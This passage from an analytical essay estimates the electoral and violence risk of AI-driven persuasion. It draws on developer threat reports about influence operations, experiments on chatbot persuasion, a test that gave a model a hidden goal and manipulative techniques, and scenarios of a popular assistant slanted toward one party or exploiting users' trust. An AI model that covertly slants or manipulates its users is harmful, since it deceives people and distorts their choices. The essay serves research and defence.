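In several cases in the threat reports, operators wanted to provoke hostility or unrest. A user linked to Rybar outlined options for a campaign in Madagascar, including inflaming protests, but OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the plans. The operator behind Radio Lengo Songo asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Iranian operators used Claude to produce material against the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority.

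The Bangladeshi operation most resembles hate radio. Its single operator wanted news that was "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers, and his fake stories included accusations that opponents were foreign agents. He targeted rural supporters with limited literacy, which is worrying because RTLM had more effect where fewer people had been to school. But the operation had no transmitter and no known following, and Anthropic found no evidence that its videos spread beyond a few accounts.

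Neither company estimates an effect on violence, and neither could from what users typed. A causal estimate would need an accidental difference in who received the material, like those created by the hills in Rwanda or the Facebook outages in Germany. A chatbot outage would not be enough, because posts that operators had already written with it would stay online.

Radio Lengo Songo may offer a better opportunity, because a researcher could use the signal-strength design to test whether attitudes or attacks changed more in places with reception after the operator began to use Claude. Comparing places with and without the signal at a single time would measure the effect of the station, not of AI. Even the comparison over time would work only if the researcher knew when AI changed the programmes and nothing else at the station changed at that point.

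### Why nobody has detected an effect

None of this evidence on covert operations or campaign texts includes a measured effect on votes or violence. That is only weak evidence that there was no effect, because few studies could have detected one. If an operation reaches 2% of voters, half of them are open to persuasion, and it wins over a tenth of that half, its side gains 0.1 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people couldn't detect a gain that small, because its margin of error is about 3 points, and no one can tell from the election result what would have happened without the operation.

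*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to influence the 2016 US election and reached an estimated 126 million users on Facebook alone. Despite this reach, researchers still disagree about what the operation achieved.

Developers also miss operations that use someone else's model. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports also described locally run Chinese models, which no American company can monitor. OpenAI traced some of the campaign's posts and found almost no engagement. The most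 popular meme on one site had 108 views. But according to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign.

Governments may also be looking less hard for influence operations. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations. Independent researchers fill some of the gap. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) used interviews to study how people use AI propaganda in Taiwan and India, but interviews cannot show how many voters it swayed.

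The published cases are not a random sample either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable ones, so the others it caught were probably smaller. Operations that nobody caught may have been more skilful. Anthropic and OpenAI also benefit from showing that they stop operations early, and OpenAI has a further stake in its report on Chinese campaigns, which concerns attacks on OpenAI itself and on the data centres it depends on.

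Low exposure is much stronger evidence that a campaign had little influence than the absence of a detected effect is, because a post that nobody sees cannot persuade anyone directly. The Kenyan tweets and the Chinese posts about tariffs therefore probably changed almost nothing. This reasoning doesn't apply to a radio station that broadcasts every day or to chatbots that millions of voters may have consulted, because their audiences may be large, and nobody has measured the effect in either case.

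## Estimating the risk from AI persuasion at scale

Nobody has measured how many votes AI persuasion has changed in a real election, but multiplying five quantities gives a rough estimate:

change in vote share = reach × effect × share that lasts × (1 − offset) × (1 + spillover)

Reach is the share of voters who see the message or talk to the chatbot. The effect is the average change in their votes immediately afterwards, in percentage points, and the share that lasts is the fraction of that change that remains on polling day. The offset is the fraction of the remaining change that opponents undo. Spillover is the change in votes among people who only heard about the message from others, as a fraction of the direct effect.

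Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 5% of voters and raises support among them by 10 pp, and 40% of that lasts. With no offset or spillover, the campaign gains 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 pp. Now suppose that 40% of voters use an AI assistant that its owner has slanted towards one party, and that regular use raises the party's support among them by a lasting 1 pp. The party gains 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 pp. The assistant has a quarter of the chatbot's lasting effect on each person, but it changes twice as many votes because it reaches eight times as many people.

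Gains this small can change the winner only in close elections. If voters switch directly between two candidates, a gain of 0.4 percentage points changes the lead by 0.8 points. If the lead is equally likely to fall anywhere from 10 points for one candidate to 10 points for the other, the slanted assistant would change the winner in 4% of elections and the campaign chatbot in 2%.

### How firm each part is

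Researchers know most about how long a chatbot's effect on opinions lasts. In several experiments, a third or more of the effect remained after about a month, and in the longest follow-up about 15% remained after five to ten months. These figures agree fairly well, but they describe paid participants' opinions rather than votes.

Experiments also give good estimates of the immediate effect on survey answers. This effect ranged from about 2 percentage points in the American presidential race to about 10 among a candidate's opponents in Canada and Poland, so 10 points is a high estimate if applied to everyone the chatbot talks to. The effect on real votes is probably smaller than the effect on survey answers.

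There is less evidence on reach. One texting company's figures imply that 0.5–2% of the people it texts exchange ten or more messages. A campaign that got 5% of all voters to talk to its chatbot would be doing remarkably well.

The German broadcasts suggest that control of a channel matters, but nobody has measured how much opposing campaigns cancel each other out. If two campaigns had equally good chatbots and equally large audiences, both could change votes without either gaining any overall.

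The only usable figure for spillover comes from Rwanda and concerns participation in violence. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates imply that for every two participants the radio station RTLM added directly, it added about one more through neighbouring villages, a spillover of 0.5, all of it among militias.

Halving reach, effect or duration halves the result, so the input that matters most is the one with the widest plausible range. Here is the campaign example with one input changed at a time:

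| Input | Value in the example | Plausible range | Gain across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 5% | 0.5% to 20% | 0.02 to 0.8 pp |
| Effect | 10 pp | 1.4 to 15 pp | 0.03 to 0.3 pp |
| Share that lasts | 40% | 15% to 100% | 0.08 to 0.5 pp |
| Offset | 0 | 80% to 0 | 0.04 to 0.2 pp |
| Spillover | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 pp |

The top of the range for reach is roughly the share of American adults who search for information with chatbots. The lowest effect is the 10 pp reduced to 14% of its size to account for real-life conditions, a discount that experts have suggested for video advertisements. All of the effect would last if the conversation took place on the eve of the vote. The 80% offset is a guess.

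Combining these ranges gives a gain with a midpoint of about 0.03 percentage points and a 90% range of roughly 0.002 to 0.4 percentage points. This assumes that each input range is a 90% range, that the inputs are independent, and that errors are proportional (lognormal). Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because the people who are easiest to reach may already be supporters, so reaching them would not change their votes. Uncertainty about reach accounts for about half of the total variance, and uncertainty about the effect for about a fifth.

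### The cost of finding an audience

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made a similar calculation in dollars. They divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and pointed out that almost all research on AI persuasion covers only the second.

In an experiment with 5,198 people, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 points remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, with a newer model, three issues and campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, the chatbot again had no advantage over the videos.

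The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms, which produced 55 conversations. Including five cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. The cost fell to $2.64 when the researchers offered people $1 to take part, and it was about $2.39 on Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. If the lasting effect is 5 percentage points, winning one supporter takes 20 conversations and costs $48–74. The researchers estimate that video advertisements cost $100 per supporter.

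That comparison depends on how much of each survey effect survives in real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals about video advertisements. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest, partly because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, but they assumed that chatbots keep all of their effect. Other assumptions reverse the result:

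| Assumption | Video advertisement, per supporter | Chatbot, per supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Videos keep 1% of their effect, chatbots 100% | $100 | $48–74 |
| Videos keep 14%, chatbots 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| Both keep 14% | $7 | $340–530 |

People who choose to start a conversation probably pay more attention than people waiting for a video to end, so chatbots may need a smaller discount. But they probably still need some discount, because Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that Prolific users engaged more with the chatbot than people who came from Meta. In the median expert's view, video is cheaper whatever discount is applied to the chatbot.

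Newer models narrow the gap but don't close it. In Chen and colleagues' August 2025 experiment, chatbots changed opinions on tuition 50% more than a video did. If the extra effect lasted, the chatbot's cost would fall to roughly $32–49 per supporter. Cheaper AI would hardly help, because running the model accounted for only five cents of the $3.68 and the rest paid for people's attention.

Persuasion at scale is also limited by how few people engage with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 supporters. That is 0.04% of the people who saw it, close to the 0.03 pp midpoint above. Even this estimate may be too high for an election, because the 5 pp effect is on opinion about a policy, and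 votes for candidates are harder to change.

### Four threat models compared

A threat model has to specify who would do the persuading and how they would reach people. The table applies the formula to three threat models about votes. It uses central values that seem reasonable and assumes no offset or spillover.

| Threat model | Reach | Lasting effect on those reached | Gain | Least certain part |
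|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert accounts | 2% | 0.13 pp | 0.003 pp | Whether a story spreads |
| Campaign chatbots | 1% | 2 pp | 0.02 pp | How many voters will talk to one |
| A slanted popular assistant | 40% | 1 pp | 0.4 pp | The effect of regular use |

The fourth threat model, state-backed incitement in a crisis, needs a different unit because the harm is violence.

### Covert accounts

The 0.13 pp for covert accounts is Kalla and Broockman's average effect for campaign mail, calls and visits shortly before a general election. A post from an unknown account probably has no more effect than those. Most of the operations that developers have exposed seem to have had a reach below the 2% assumed here.

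Radio studies are a poor guide to the size of this effect because Coughlin and Salem had listeners who came back every week, whereas a fake account usually starts with no audience or reputation. The studies do suggest why low costs have made so little difference. RTLM's founders needed a transmitter and popular programmes, and cheaper scripts would not have replaced either. AI lets an operator write more posts, but most people will not see them.

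An average also hides the main danger, that one invented story among thousands spreads widely because prominent people repeat it. Estimating the chance and effect of such a story is better than multiplying posts by views. Suppose an operation has a 5% chance of placing a story that reaches 30% of voters and changes the votes of 0.5% of those it reaches. The operation would gain 0.15 percentage points if it succeeded, but 0.0075 points on average. AI increases the risk only if it raises that 5% chance, and nobody has shown that it does.

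Votes may also be the wrong outcome to measure. VKontakte and Twitter increased hate crime mainly in places that were already hostile, and small groups of extremists can do harm without any change in average opinion.

### Campaign chatbots

Experiments with chatbots are better evidence of how persuasive chatbots are than studies of radio propaganda, because a radio broadcaster cannot answer a listener's objections. In the largest experiment, AI was more persuasive in conversation than a written argument was, while personalisation added only 0.4 points. The table's estimate of 2 percentage points is based on the assumptions that the immediate effect is 5 percentage points and that 40% of it lasts.

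As with radio, people choose what to engage with, so the opponents whom chatbots moved most in experiments may be the least willing to reply to a campaign's chatbot. The radio studies also suggest larger effects where voters have weak loyalties or little information, as in a local race or a ballot measure. If a chatbot reached 2% of voters in such a contest a week before the vote, with an immediate effect of 15 percentage points, the gain could be 0.2 or 0.3 points.

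Chatbots may help a campaign more by increasing turnout among its supporters than by persuading people. In the petition experiments, the choice of strategy made little difference to signing, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all. Supporters are easier to engage than opponents. However, signing a petition during a paid survey is much easier than going to vote.

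Rival chatbots would reduce the net gain, but the contest could still do harm. Both sides might make false claims, and a party that could not afford the advertising would be unable to respond.

### A popular assistant with a slant

A slanted assistant most resembles German radio in 1933, when the Nazis took over a network that people already listened to. Within five weeks, radio's effect on the Nazi vote had reversed. The owner of a popular assistant, or a government with power over the owner, could likewise change the content that existing users receive. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that someone who gained control of such systems could quickly run mass persuasion campaigns, but they did not test this. No one has yet measured how a slanted assistant affects votes.

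A lasting effect of 1 pp is therefore an assumption, though the evidence from broadcasting makes it plausible. Salem's persuasion rate implies about 1.5 votes per 100 listeners, after years on air. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay Barnes wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model, reports that about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. A net shift of 1 pp among users would be a large effect for one product, equal to a fifth of all that switching, in both directions and from every cause.

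The definition of reach matters as much here as the definition of the audience did for Fox News. Perhaps 40% of voters use the assistant, but if only 2% ask it about the election, those 2% would have to shift by 20 pp to produce the same 0.4 pp. None of the election experiments found a shift that large. The estimate should use the 40% figure only if the slant also affects people through ordinary use, such as news summaries or answers about the economy.

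Radio listeners in Germany could not easily find a rival station with the opposite view. Most people can switch assistants, but their willingness to do so depends on noticing the slant. A slant could go unnoticed for longer in an assistant than on the radio, because an assistant gives each user a different answer in private, while everyone could hear the same broadcast. Once users noticed, they might distrust everything else the assistant told them, much as sceptical listeners come to distrust a station that makes false accusations.

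A government that blocked foreign AI assistants and controlled domestic ones would face less competition. Competition also has limits, as in East Germany, where many people watched West German television mainly for entertainment.

### State-backed incitement in a crisis

RTLM is the obvious comparison for incitement, but its figures come from Rwanda, where the authorities were already organising mass murder. Suppose that 100,000 people would take part in violence without any broadcasts. If broadcasts accounted for 10% of all participants, as RTLM's did, they would add about 11,000 people. The uncertainty in Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate makes the range about 2,000 to 22,000. If AI made the broadcasts a fifth more effective, it would add about 2,200 more to the central estimate.

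The one-fifth figure is invented, and so is any figure for the chance of such a crisis, because that chance can't be estimated from the broadcast studies. If the chance were 1% a year, the expected number of extra participants would be 22 a year, but the actual number would be zero in nearly every year and in the thousands in a rare crisis year.

The radio evidence applies best if AI writes material for a station or another public channel. All listeners would still hear the same words and know that their neighbours had heard them, which may explain much of RTLM's influence. AI could increase a broadcast's effect where a shortage of material limits it. The appeals to the LRA had little effect until they ran for more than an hour a day, and a small station with an AI scriptwriter could easily fill that time in several languages.

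Private conversations would lack that shared public signal. However, dialogue might frighten people more effectively than a broadcast, and personalised messages might avoid backfiring. No experiment has tested either possibility.

Fading effects and replies from opponents both limit the risk from persuasion in elections, but they give little protection against incitement to violence. Persuasion that fades over a month can still lead to a killing the same day, and opponents may have no time or freedom to reply.

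### Will future AI be a much stronger persuader?

Those who think fears of AI disinformation are exaggerated mostly argue that its reach would be limited. People have little attention to spare, and those who follow politics mainly use sources they already trust. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier point out that people who want conspiratorial or anti-establishment material already have plenty of it. AI-generated material would then give the same audience more to choose from without enlarging it.

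The sceptics add that trust is hard to earn and easy to lose, because rival sources benefit from exposing a liar. They also argue that governments and large news organisations will have better AI than fringe propagandists. This last argument is weaker than the others, because better AI on one side does not necessarily undo persuasion by the other, particularly if their audiences do not overlap. As some sceptics acknowledge, it also does not apply if the government or a large company is doing the persuading.

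Barnes accepts much of the sceptics' case. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes the effects of past propaganda as small, typically 1–2 percentage points of vote share, and argues that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in a short conversation with a stranger. Barnes is concerned about long relationships. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but propagandists have only a limited number of people to provide personal attention. AI companions and assistants would remove that limit.

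One of Barnes's scenarios is an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that the user also trusts it on questions they can't check. The user lets it summarise the news and finds it hard to leave. Barnes gave a 30% chance that this would be technically possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. Barnes gave the same chance for a companion with as much influence as an opinionated partner, and 15% for an AI that could win lasting trust from half the people it talked to, even after warning them that it might lie. Barnes calls these numbers "very made-up".

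A related argument is that even a gradual improvement in persuasion could make people less likely to leave an ideology and societies worse at recognising and solving shared problems. The formula for votes would not measure that kind of harm.

The best reply to Barnes is that useful assistants compete with each other, so a company that used its users' trust to spread propaganda would risk losing them to a rival. Barnes's best answer is that users may not notice, or may depend too much on one product to leave. The dispute is therefore largely about assistants that people use every day, while most experiments have tested a single conversation with an unfamiliar one. The small benefit of personalisation in those experiments does not refute Barnes's scenario, which depends on trust built over months rather than on better-tailored arguments.

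If an assistant used by 40% of voters had a lasting effect of 0.1 percentage points on its users' votes, as sceptics might expect, its favoured party would gain 0.04 points overall. If the effect were 5 points, as an influential friend might achieve, the party would gain 2 points. An experiment that gave people differently slanted assistants for several months could narrow that range more than further studies of single conversations, although it would raise serious ethical problems.

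### How developers and the EU define manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it tests for. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts through its interactions with people, and if this would probably cause harm on a severe scale beyond what would occur without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

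The definition covers chatbots and assistants better than covert accounts, because an operator can spread AI-written posts to people who never interact with the model. It does mention scale, though, which makes the number of people reached relevant.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from persuasion by its method, which bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They count manipulation as harmful in itself, whether or not it succeeds.

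EU rules focus more on outcomes. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI practices that influence people subliminally or exploit their weaknesses, but only if those practices cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

Neither approach works well for a slightly slanted assistant. It might make no false claims and put no improper pressure on anyone, so a test for manipulative methods could miss it. It might also change the outcome of an election without significantly harming any single user. Akbulut and colleagues recognise that small individual harms can add up to a large social one, which is one reason they measure effects below the EU's threshold.

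### What the tests measure

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model for at least five exchanges, or read cards that argued for one side. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt or fear. In another, they gave it the same goal but did not ask for those techniques and told it not to deceive.

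In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use such techniques, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Counting manipulative techniques is therefore a poor substitute for measuring persuasion. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a test on Americans or Britons may not predict the risk elsewhere.

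The comparison with cards is useful because it estimates what AI adds to ordinary one-sided information. It does not give the AI's total effect, because the cards were persuasive too. The study covered only one of the five parts of the formula, and it measured beliefs and small actions, such as willingness to sign a petition, straight after the conversation.

Other tests are less informative. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that nearly all the models tested persuaded an AI "voter", OpenAI's o4-mini, more than half the time. An AI voter has no party loyalty, neighbours or reason to end the conversation. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion mainly because raters found its messages persuasive, and such impressions rarely match actual effects.

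Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation and includes independent external testing of it. However, its section on safeguards against misuse covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer could fill some of the gaps in persuasion testing by using its own records to measure how many people ask about elections and how often they return.

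### Defences

Reach is the main source of uncertainty and the main obstacle for propagandists, so the most useful defences against covert accounts keep them from gaining an audience. Platforms can remove networks of fake accounts early and look closely at stories that prominent people are starting to repeat. Counting AI-written posts is much less useful. Developers see the requests made to their models but not how many people view the results, so they can help by sharing what they find with platforms, which have that data.

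Telling people they are talking to an AI is worthwhile because it is honest, but it does little to make the AI less persuasive. When Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot present itself as either a human or an AI, its effect was the same. Disclosure may still reduce the number of people a campaign reaches, since some people dislike campaigns that use AI and may decline to talk.

For assistants, the priority is to detect a slant and make it easy for users to switch. Independent auditors could regularly ask competing assistants the same political questions, from accounts that appear to belong to different kinds of users, and publish any changes in the answers. They would also need real conversations, donated by volunteers, because standard questions would miss a slant in everyday answers. If an update did change an assistant's politics, researchers could compare its users with users of other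 assistants before and after the update, as Adena and colleagues compared German towns before and after the Nazis took over the radio. Users would depend less on one owner if rules let them move their history to another assistant.

Refusals by AI models are a partial defence against incitement. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, four leading models almost always agreed to argue for controversial or conspiratorial claims, but agreed less often to argue for plainly harmful ones. GPT models and Claude models have since become better at refusing, while Gemini models have become worse. Refusals cannot stop someone who runs an open model without safeguards, or who writes the material without AI, as RTLM's presenters did.

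Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach its manipulation threshold, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. This is reasonable for elections, where journalists and opponents usually have weeks to respond, but less so for a crisis like the Rwandan genocide, where most of the killing took place within the first month. In such a crisis, defences have to be in place beforehand: local stations that people already trust, an agreed way to judge when a broadcast has become incitement, and someone with the authority and equipment to interrupt it.
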